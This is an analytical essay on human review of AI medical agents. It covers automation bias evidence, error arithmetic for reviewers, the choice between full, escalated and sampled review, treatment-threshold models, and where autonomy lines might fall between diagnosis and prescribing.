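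In the best-known trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez's critical review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI. Doctors now use it far more, so the gap may have narrowed. In a more recent simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI did not differ significantly from AI alone, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

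Doctors can still catch diagnoses that AI misses. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes research that pooled diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups beat individual doctors, individual models, doctor-only groups and model-only groups, because doctors and models tended to miss different things. The doctors made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers, and a formula combined them. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may lose some of that independence.

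There is also good evidence from real patients that AI can improve doctors' work. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms and helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each one. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. But the trial had no group in which AI alone read the mammograms, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

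### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Whether review reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of the agent's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first part is the agent's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*.

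Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the agent's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 prescriptions.

| Agent's error rate | Agent's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 (8.7%) |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 294 | 414 (4.14%) |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 300 | 306 (3.06%) |

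With this reviewer, review reduces errors only if the agent is wrong more than about 7% of the time. Below that rate, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove, because there are few errors to catch and many correct decisions to overturn by mistake. The last row is Emanuel's example of an agent that is right 99.9% of the time. Even a reviewer who caught all of that agent's errors would reduce the total only if they overturned fewer than one in a thousand of its correct decisions.

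The weakness in the argument is that *o* may fall as the agent improves, because doctors who learn that an agent is seldom wrong may overrule it less. If the reviewer in the second row wrongly overturned only 0.5% of correct decisions, the error rate would fall from 2% to 1.69%. The *JAMA* argument therefore holds only if doctors keep overruling the agent more often than its record justifies. They might, but they might also come to trust the agent so much that they catch almost none of its errors, and review would then have little effect either way.

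A reviewer can change the agent's decision without making an error. For example, if a doctor replaces nitrofurantoin with another suitable antibiotic for the woman with cystitis, her treatment is no worse. A service that counted all such changes as mistakes would underrate its reviewers.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The main threat to *c* is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The 39% is close to the 40% assumed above, but the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

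Wrong suggestions can have an even stronger effect than missing ones. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers both graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers graded only 19.8% correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a product in clinical use would get it wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen at work.

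In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors practising in Pakistan whose training should have helped them catch AI errors. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

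If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the doctors were still right in about 60% of those cases. That is better than the mammogram readers did, but it may overstate how well the doctors catch AI errors. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the correct answers came from doctors who never saw the bad advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it.

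Better design can help reviewers notice errors. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in half of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. The result is encouraging for human review, although some of the improvement came from the three models' checks.

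The over-reliance known as automation bias also happens with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A consultant who signs off a junior doctor's plans may miss errors for the same reason. It would therefore be unfair to compare clinicians' review of AI decisions with ideal supervision, which hospitals do not have now.

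There is less evidence about *o*, the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. The *JAMA* article points to algorithm aversion, in which people distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among experts. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model outperformed most of them at reading chest X-rays, yet giving them its results did not improve their average accuracy. They gave its output too little weight. Neither finding shows how often doctors would cancel correct prescriptions, so the 3% used above is only an illustration.

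### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as they come to depend on AI. The usual evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Among colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, the proportion that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

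The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill. But the patients before and after differed in some respects, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Neither the average number of adenomas per patient nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly.

A Norwegian study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but were not significantly better or worse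 after it was removed.

The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of vigilance may therefore be temporary for doctors who return to working alone. But a clinician who reviews an agent's orders every day keeps using AI, as the Polish doctors did, so the loss could persist.

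A similar loss of skill would change the earlier arithmetic only modestly. If the share of errors a reviewer corrects fell from 40% to just under 32%, the same proportional drop as in the Polish detection rate, the agent's break-even error rate would rise from 7% to 8.7%. Nobody has measured whether doctors who review prescriptions lose skill in this way.

### What a count of errors leaves out

The formula weights all errors equally, but missing a kidney infection is much worse than needlessly delaying treatment for cystitis. For every 10,000 orders from the agent with a 2% error rate, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and adds 294. Review therefore does more good than harm only if the corrected errors are, on average, at least 3.7 times as harmful as the added ones.

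Review could easily increase the number of errors and still reduce harm. Suppose the agent's errors are missed kidney infections, and the reviewer's are mostly requests for patients to come in for unnecessary examinations. If each agent error does 10 units of harm and each reviewer error does 1, the agent's 200 errors do 2,000 units without review. With review, the agent's remaining 120 errors do 1,200 units and the reviewer's 294 errors do 294, for a total of 1,494. Review has roughly doubled the number of errors and cut the harm by about a quarter.

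The severity of errors can also make review harmful. With an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 400 errors and adds 270, so review reduces the total. But if the added errors are more than about one and a half times as harmful as the corrected ones, for instance because the reviewer cancels antibiotics for women who do have kidney infections, patients would be better off without review. A service can't tell from an agent's published accuracy score whether review helps its patients. It needs to know which errors its reviewers catch and which they cause.

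The physician Sumant Ranji objects more broadly to relying on such scores. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he replies to the *JAMA* article that decades of work on healthcare quality have taught doctors not to assume that doing better at a measurable task produces better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where advice from a language model improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Southwick reports a similar comment on X by the cardiologist Eric Topol, who called the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven" because the studies did not take place in real medical practice.

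Ranji's objection is a good reason to withhold judgement on whether AI alone gives better care, but it applies to human review as well. The Kenyan clinicians worked with AI and did not get better outcomes, and the studies above that compare reviewers with AI alone measured answers to cases, not whether patients recovered. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most of the 140 studies it covers reported benefits from combining people and AI, but usually judged those benefits on short-term tasks.

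John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, thinks the comparison misses what doctors do. He told Axios that medicine is "an art" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would probably say no, and a patient with chest pain needs someone to examine them and act within minutes. That is a reason to have a doctor at the bedside, but a doctor who approves the cystitis order from another building never meets the woman and has little opportunity to practise the art Whyte describes.

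Doctors who see one patient at a time are poorly placed to notice a pattern of errors, which weakens the argument that their review would catch an agent that began to go wrong. An agent's performance can drift when its patients change or a developer updates it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been receiving those alerts without recognising how bad the model was.

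Reviewers' decisions can reveal drift if someone collects them. A sudden rise in cancelled nitrofurantoin orders after an update would be reason to investigate. Sánchez suggests studying how often doctors overrule AI, but warns that a rate near zero could mean either that the agent is excellent or that doctors are signing without reading.

Review also keeps a person answerable for each decision, which matters even if review prevents no errors. But a medical director can answer for the whole system without anyone signing every order, and a reviewer who has hundreds of orders to approve may only appear accountable.

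### Which cases should a clinician check?

A service can have clinicians check every order, only the ones the agent escalates, or a random sample. Each arrangement finds different errors.

| Cases reviewed | What clinicians can catch | What they will tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the order goes out | Visible errors in any patient's order, in time to stop them | Errors that look plausible, facts missing from the record, and patterns across patients |
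| Escalated cases | Errors the agent suspects it may be making | Errors the agent makes with confidence |
| A random sample, usually afterwards | Common errors of every kind, including confident ones, and changes in the error rate | Most individual errors, and rare dangerous ones |

Reviewing every case makes most sense when an agent is new and nobody knows how often it is wrong. It is also the only one of the three options that gives every patient a chance of having a doctor catch an error the agent made with confidence. That chance is smaller than it looks if the doctor sees only what the patient typed, because any false answer will mislead the doctor as it misled the agent.

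Escalation sends the reviewer the cases where errors are most common. Suppose the agent with a 2% error rate escalates 1,000 of its 10,000 cases, and these contain 120 of its 200 errors. The same reviewer would correct 48 of those errors and introduce 26 new ones, leaving 178 across all 10,000 cases, compared with 200 without review and 414 if the reviewer checked every case. The reviewer would also read only a tenth as many orders as when checking them all.

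This works only if the agent's confidence reliably predicts its accuracy. If the 1,000 escalated cases had the same error rate as the rest, the reviewer would correct eight errors and introduce 29, raising the total number of errors to 221. The clinicians who rated badly calibrated escalation as less safe than no escalation may have been right.

Doctors may also do better with escalated cases if they don't see the agent's suggestion. In the chest X-ray research, AI helped most when the doctor was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI suggestions made doctors perform worse. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who led that research, has proposed letting AI read the cases it is confident about and giving doctors the rest, with AI help only if the doctor is unsure.

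Reviewers need to check random samples of the cases that this arrangement leaves to AI. If an agent makes a particular mistake in one of every 100 orders, a sample of 300 orders has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If reviewers recognise the mistake only 40% of the time, their chance of finding one falls to about 70%. For a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 orders, the sample has only a 3% chance of containing an example. A service concerned about a rare but deadly drug interaction would need to check every order automatically, because sampling would almost certainly find it too late.

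With only 300 orders to check, though, clinicians can be thorough. They can diagnose each patient before looking at the agent's answer, call her to ask about anything the form left out, and find out whether she got better. Before relying on reviewers to protect patients, the service can also plant known errors among the orders, as Qazi and colleagues did, and measure how many the reviewers catch.

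## Is there a principled difference between diagnosing and treating?

Estimating how likely a disease is differs from deciding what to do about it, because only the decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Diagnosis can involve both, so this distinction doesn't match the one between diagnosis and treatment. If an agent reports "cystitis" instead of a 90% chance of cystitis, it has also decided that 90% is high enough to make the diagnosis, and that decision can harm the patient before anyone prescribes a drug.

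### The case for stopping at the diagnosis

The simplest argument for letting AI diagnose but not prescribe is that a diagnosis is a judgement of fact, while a treatment acts on the body. If an agent wrongly tells the woman with burning urination that she has cystitis, she is misinformed. If it also prescribes nitrofurantoin, she may take a drug that she doesn't need and that occasionally damages the lungs.

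A clinician can also correct a diagnosis before it causes harm. A GP who reads "cystitis" in the record can ask about back pain and change the diagnosis in a few minutes. This works only if somebody reads the record before treatment starts. When an AI agent goes straight from diagnosing to prescribing, the order may reach the pharmacy within a second of the diagnosis. The chance to revise a diagnosis therefore depends on how the service is organised.

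Treatment also needs consent, which has no bearing on whether the woman has cystitis. She might sensibly refuse an antibiotic if the last one made her ill and she would rather wait two days. Some respondents in *The Clinician's Veto* feared that AI prescribing would weaken this kind of shared decision-making.

However, patients must also consent to biopsies and HIV tests, so the need for consent doesn't separate treatment from diagnosis. It also doesn't obviously require a human to obtain the consent. An agent could describe the options, ask a patient which side effects she minds most and record her answer, which some hurried doctors don't do. The need for consent does rule out an agent that picks a drug without asking her.

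### Why a probability cannot settle a prescription

Even with a perfect estimate of the probability of disease, a doctor deciding whether to treat would still need to know the treatment threshold, the probability above which treatment is worthwhile. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a way to calculate this threshold from the benefits and harms of treatment.

The derivation in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) starts by giving each of the four possible outcomes a value for the patient, called a utility.

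| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | *U*₁ | *U*₂ |
| Doctor does not treat | *U*₃ | *U*₄ |

If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected value of treating is *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂, and the expected value of not treating is *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄. Treating is better when:

*p*(*U*₁ − *U*₃) > (1 − *p*)(*U*₄ − *U*₂)

The difference *U*₁ − *U*₃ is the benefit of treating a sick patient, *B*. The difference *U*₄ − *U*₂ is the harm of treating a healthy one, *H*. Treating is therefore better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

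*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The threshold, or the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile, is 10% if the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm and 50% if they are equal. Tuberculous meningitis has a low threshold because untreated patients almost certainly die. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* therefore advises doctors to start treatment at a moderate probability whatever the test result, since even a good test misses some cases.

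The most likely diagnosis can be a poor guide to action. Suppose the agent puts the woman's chance of cystitis at 90% and her chance of an early kidney infection at 8%. If it reports only "cystitis", the next step is nitrofurantoin. But suppose the benefit of examining a woman with a kidney infection is 19 times the harm of examining a woman without one. An examination is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a kidney infection is above 5%, so a clinician should examine this woman even though she probably doesn't have one.

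Pauker and Kassirer extended the method to tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper limit, the doctor should treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both limits follow from the treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test.

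Suppose a doctor treats when the chance of infection is above 10%, and a harmless urine test gives the right answer for 80% of women with an infection and 80% of women without one. Testing makes sense only if the chance of infection before the test is between about 3% and 31%. Above 31%, a negative result would still leave the chance above 10%, so the doctor would treat anyway. This fits the guidance that symptoms alone can justify treating an isolated episode of cystitis.

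*H* and *B* depend partly on the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If the benefit is nine times the harm for most women, their threshold is 10%, but a woman who minds the side effects twice as much has a threshold of 18%.

Drugs that prevent illness need a different calculation. A man who has taken blood pressure tablets for years certainly has high blood pressure, and he takes the tablets to avoid a stroke. When treatment aims to prevent a later event, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the diagnosis as certain. They then divide the harm of the treatment by the share of events it prevents, and compare the result with the patient's risk of the event without treatment. Their example is preventing further blood clots.

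Suppose the man's tablets prevent a quarter of strokes but cause an equally serious injury in 1% of patients. They are worth taking if his risk of a stroke is above 4%. If he considers the injury twice as bad as a stroke, his risk would have to be above 8%. Two men with the same diagnosis and the same 6% risk could therefore both be right to make opposite choices.

Any agent that prescribes has a built-in weighting of harms and benefits, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Decision2Care, Bao and colleagues' emergency-care agent, selects a category of drug when it estimates at least a 50% probability that the drug is indicated. A drug is "indicated" only if it is likely to do more good than harm, so this probability is different from the probability of disease. The agent records the probability, but a doctor who reads "0.6" can't tell how much weight the model gave each possible side effect.

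The weighting might also not be the patient's. Isaac Kohane of Harvard argues in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) that a deeper ethical problem than biased data arises when human feedback teaches a system whose perspectives to prioritise, which could be those of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers. Two agents could agree on the chance of disease and still prescribe differently because one was trained to consider the cost of the drug.

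### What a pause between the steps is worth

A clinician who reviews the diagnosis before treatment can stop a wrong diagnosis from leading to a wrong prescription. Suppose an agent diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, chooses the right drug for 95% of those, and gets the safety check right for 98% of the patients who remain. It gets every step right for about 84% of patients (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98). If a clinician catches and corrects half of the wrong diagnoses, 95% of diagnoses are right and the share of patients for whom every step is right rises to about 88%.

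This calculation assumes that a wrong diagnosis always leads to the wrong treatment and that the clinician never spoils a correct diagnosis. The table shows what happens if either assumption fails.

| Situation | Correct treatment without a checkpoint | Correct treatment with a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 83.8% | 88.4% |
| 60% of wrong diagnoses call for the same treatment as the right one | 89.4% | 91.2% |
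| The clinician also overturns 3% of correct diagnoses | 83.8% | 85.9% |

In each of the lower rows, the checkpoint gains only about two percentage points instead of nearly five.

The calculation also requires developers to measure each later step only on patients for whom the earlier steps went right. If they measure every step on all patients, the same three figures are consistent with anywhere from 83% to 90% of patients getting through without an error. The share is lowest if no patient suffers more than one error, and highest if all the later errors happen to patients the agent has already misdiagnosed. Some overlap is likely, because one false entry in a record can cause errors at several steps.

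A later step can also correct an earlier one. Bao and colleagues describe a patient with appendicitis and a recorded allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. Their agent first chose a combination that included ceftriaxone, a related drug. Its safety check flagged that choice, then flagged a second related drug, and finally passed a combination that contained neither.

The assumption that a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment is the most doubtful of these. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's AI renewals, has published results that seem to contradict it. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's agent with clinicians in 500 consecutive online urgent care visits. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, but their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. If those figures can be taken at face value, almost no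 disagreement about a diagnosis affected the treatment, and a checkpoint between diagnosis and treatment would have achieved very little.

But the 99.2% depends on a generous definition of a match. An OpenAI language model compared the plans, and it was instructed to accept different drugs of the same class and plans that differed only because one included a test to confirm the diagnosis. The clinicians had also received the agent's notes before they met the patients, which could have made their plans more like the agent's. Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings show agreement, not accuracy.

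One of their published examples shows that plans scored as matching could still differ in important ways. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The agent thought a viral infection was most likely and proposed a strep test, with amoxicillin, an antibiotic, only if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just had strep throat, diagnosed strep and decided to treat it without waiting for a test. The language model scored the diagnoses as different but the plans as matching, even though the woman might never have taken an antibiotic under the agent's plan.

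The agent's plans in the other three published examples also included drugs to give only if a test confirmed the diagnosis. A clinician can use a plan like that, but a pharmacy can't dispense "amoxicillin if strep is confirmed". An agent that prescribes alone has to either order the test and wait or prescribe a drug without the result. The study did not measure how well Doctronic's agent would make that choice.

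The 81% figure also understates how often the agent and the clinicians agreed on diagnoses. A physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes that the language model had scored as having different leading diagnoses. In 36 of them, the agent and the clinician had named the same illness in different words. Counting these as matches raises the agreement to about 88%, which further narrows the gap between diagnosis and treatment. The physician preferred the agent's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine, but could tell from the style which note was the agent's.

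Hayat and colleagues also cite a study of a different system, made by K Health, in which the AI's recommendations matched clinicians' in only 56.8% of 461 online visits. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to ask what each counted as agreement.

People have used the 99% figure to argue for giving AI more autonomy. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), the results impressed the state department that approved the renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told the magazine that AI could soon prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections. For both illnesses, a large part of the decision is whether to test before treating, which the study's scoring largely left out.

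Other tests have found treatment harder than diagnosis. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), an AI doctor diagnosed 91.3% of 254 cases correctly but scored only 54.5% for treatment. If it chose the right treatment only when its diagnosis was right, correcting half of the wrong diagnoses would raise the treatment score to just 57%. Most of its errors came after the diagnosis, so a clinician would have to check the treatment order. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, however, both the AI and the physicians scored higher for their management plans than for their diagnoses. A service should therefore find out where its own agent makes errors before deciding which step a person should check.

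Clinicians don't have to check every patient's diagnosis. Bao and colleagues used their agent's confidence to send about half of its 546 cases to a clinician, and that half contained 67 of its 71 wrong diagnoses. In the other half, the agent was right 98.5% of the time. These were emergency patients with scans and blood tests on record, and confidence predicted accuracy less well when the information was false. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, the agent was confident enough to skip clinician review in only 4% of cases, and only 84% of those diagnoses were right. An online service that relies on what patients type could have the same problem.

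### When a diagnosis is already a decision

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a scientist should want much stronger evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Heather Douglas, quoted in *Inductive Risk*, regards this use of social values as "part of an ideal for scientific reasoning" and not merely something scientists happen to do.

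A doctor who tells a patient "it's cystitis" makes the same kind of judgement. The doctor has stopped looking for a kidney infection because the remaining chance of one seems small enough, given the harm a mistake could do. If kidney infections were harmless, the doctor could reasonably have stopped sooner. Diagnosis therefore already involves the weighing of harms that supposedly belongs to treatment.

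A defender of the line could answer that whoever makes the diagnosis should report only a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner considered and rejected this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 90% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought that the scientist's proper job was to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept them. How serious a mistake would be depends on what people will do with the hypothesis, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. Test results might justify giving a batch of polio vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. The evidence would be the same in both cases, so Jeffrey saw no sense in asking whether it was good enough in general.

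Jeffrey's view seems better for medical AI. Researchers can check whether patients given a 90% chance of cystitis have it nine times in ten without agreeing on who should get an antibiotic. Rudner is right that developers make value judgements when they decide how much evidence an agent should gather, but such a judgement affects a patient less directly than a cut-off that determines whether anyone examines her.

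If we accept Jeffrey's view, however, the line falls between a probability and a diagnosis, which is earlier than the line between diagnosis and treatment. A clinician who is told "90% cystitis, 8% kidney infection" can choose to prescribe an antibiotic or examine the patient, but one who is told only "cystitis" doesn't learn about the possible kidney infection that would be the reason for the examination.

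Diagnoses also have consequences of their own. In *Death Sentences*, John (2022) compares a diagnosis to a judge's verdict, which states a fact and also changes someone's status. A guilty verdict makes a defendant liable to punishment. A diagnosis gives a patient a claim to healthcare or time off work, and can also make insurance more expensive. John thinks only a medical professional has the authority to change a patient's status in this way. If employers and insurers began to accept an agent's diagnoses as they accept a doctor's, the agent would in practice have that authority too.

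Even a correct diagnosis can do harm. John's main example is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a growth of abnormal cells in the milk ducts that doctors often regard as an early stage of breast cancer. Screening detects it in women with no symptoms, and some of these growths would never have caused any. John cites an estimate that 3.3% of women die of breast cancer within 20 years of a DCIS diagnosis, although that figure includes women who had treatment. A woman who learns she has DCIS may choose surgery and radiotherapy she did not need. Biddle's *Epistemic Risks in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes a similar conflict between the risk of failing to treat and the risk of overdiagnosis.

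John asks whether the mistake in such cases lies in the treatment or in calling DCIS a cancer. The answer affects what a doctor may keep from a patient. Hiding a correct diagnosis because patients tend to overreact to it looks paternalistic, but if the category itself is wrong, there is nothing to hide. An agent that reads scans and issues diagnoses would take a side in this dispute every time it reported DCIS as cancer.

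A missed diagnosis does harm because the disease goes untreated. If an agent tells a patient with tuberculous meningitis that the headache is a migraine, the patient may die even though the agent ordered nothing. A rule that allowed AI to diagnose but not to prescribe would not prevent this. It might even make false reassurance seem less serious than a wrong prescription, although for this disease false reassurance is far worse.

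Doctors sometimes treat a patient in order to reach a diagnosis. A French GP interviewed for *Understanding the prescription of antidepressants* called prescribing antidepressants "a kind of therapeutic trial". If patients stopped the drug after a month and were doing well, the GP concluded that they had not had major depression. This reasoning is risky because people can recover for other reasons.

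A case report, *Diagnostic Uncertainty in a Patient With Late-Onset Hypogonadism-Like Symptoms*, warns doctors not to use testosterone treatment as a diagnostic test. It recommends deciding in advance what would count as a failure to respond and what to investigate next. An agent could follow such a plan only if it stayed in touch with the patient. For these illnesses, a system that could diagnose but never treat would lack part of the evidence.

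### Other places to draw the line

Several other boundaries might limit what an agent may do alone. The table shows how four of them apply to the woman with cystitis, the man who wants a repeat prescription for his blood pressure tablets, and a woman whose screening and biopsy suggest DCIS.

| Line | Cystitis | Blood pressure renewal | DCIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between information and action | The agent may say that she has cystitis but not order a drug | The agent may remind him that his tablets are running out but not renew them | The agent may tell her that she has DCIS |
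| Between reversible and irreversible steps | The agent may order a short course if someone will notice when it fails | The agent may renew the tablets for a limited time | The agent may not arrange surgery, and arguably may not announce the diagnosis |
| Between routine and novel cases | The agent may treat her if her case is typical | The agent may renew the tablets if nothing has changed | The agent may diagnose DCIS and recommend the usual treatment |
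| Between settled and value-laden choices | The agent may treat her if she wants an antibiotic | The agent may renew the tablets if he is still content with them | The agent may not choose between surgery and monitoring |

The line between information and action is the easiest to enforce, because an order leaves a record. Regulators use a similar line to classify the risks of medical software, although devices such as automated insulin pumps already act without anyone approving each dose. It handles the three cases badly. It would bar software from the renewal, which is probably the safest of the decisions, but let it tell a woman that she has cancer. It also relies on somebody else considering the information before acting on it. If the agent tells the woman with cystitis to finish the antibiotics in her bathroom cabinet, it has only given her information, but the effect is close to that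 of a prescription.

Reversibility is a better guide to harm. A clinician can stop a course of nitrofurantoin after one dose but can't undo an operation. But reversibility depends on time. If the woman has a kidney infection, the first tablet does little damage, but three days of the wrong drug could put her in hospital. Inaction can also do irreversible harm, since the man could have a stroke if nobody renews his tablets. Even if a doctor withdraws a diagnosis of DCIS, the patient may already have spent weeks thinking she had cancer. A rule based on reversibility must therefore cover diagnoses, delays and refusals as well as drugs.

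The line between routine and novel cases comes closest to what clinicians say they would accept, such as low-risk renewals in America and treatment covered by standard guidelines in China. A good reason to draw the line there is that developers can test an agent thoroughly on common cases. But somebody has to recognise that a case is routine, and the dangerous version of cystitis can look exactly like the ordinary one until a clinician presses on the patient's back. Common cases can also be hard, as with DCIS, which is a familiar finding for screening services but leaves almost every woman who has it with a difficult choice of treatment.

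DCIS is different because the choice of treatment is value-laden. Two women with identical scans may reasonably disagree about whether to have surgery, and even a more accurate agent couldn't show which of them was right. In the other cases, whether the choice is settled depends on the patient. Treating cystitis is settled if the woman wants an antibiotic, but value-laden if she would rather wait. The man's renewal is settled until the tablets start to make him dizzy and he wonders whether they are worth taking. A service would have to ask him whether he still wants them, because it couldn't tell from his last prescription.

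This line does not measure danger, which is a serious gap. The choice of drug for a kidney infection is settled, since almost everyone agrees that it needs an antibiotic that reaches the kidney, but an agent that fails to recognise the infection will still give the woman the wrong drug. A value-laden choice requires the patient's judgement, but not always a clinician's. She may want a doctor's help if she has never compared such risks before, or she may know what she wants after reading a clear explanation.

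The tests of reversibility and patients' values work better together than either does alone. Testing for reversibility limits the damage when an agent gets the facts wrong, and testing for values stops it from making a choice that belongs to the patient. The two tests would let an agent do more for the woman with cystitis than most clinicians now accept. It could order a short course of antibiotics that she had chosen, provided that it had seriously considered a kidney infection and that someone would find out within a day or two if she got worse. For DCIS, the tests would allow less than a rule that permits diagnosis and forbids treatment. An agent could give the specialist a probability, but it should not tell the woman on its own that she has cancer.

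## What do machines that already diagnose or treat alone show?

Machines can make some medical decisions safely without a clinician reviewing each one, if someone has first narrowed the decision to a single question. Software already detects diabetic eye disease, clears normal chest X-rays and adjusts insulin doses, and public defibrillators decide whether a collapsed person needs an electric shock. In each case, people have worked out what kind of problem the patient may have before the machine starts, whereas an AI agent that receives a message about burning urination has to work that out itself.

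### Diagnosis without treatment

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, but treatment works best when doctors find it early. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software used to check photographs taken at a primary care practice for retinopathy. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised.

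The software determines only whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the practice refers her to an eye specialist, who examines her before any treatment. If not, she should be checked again in a year. The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

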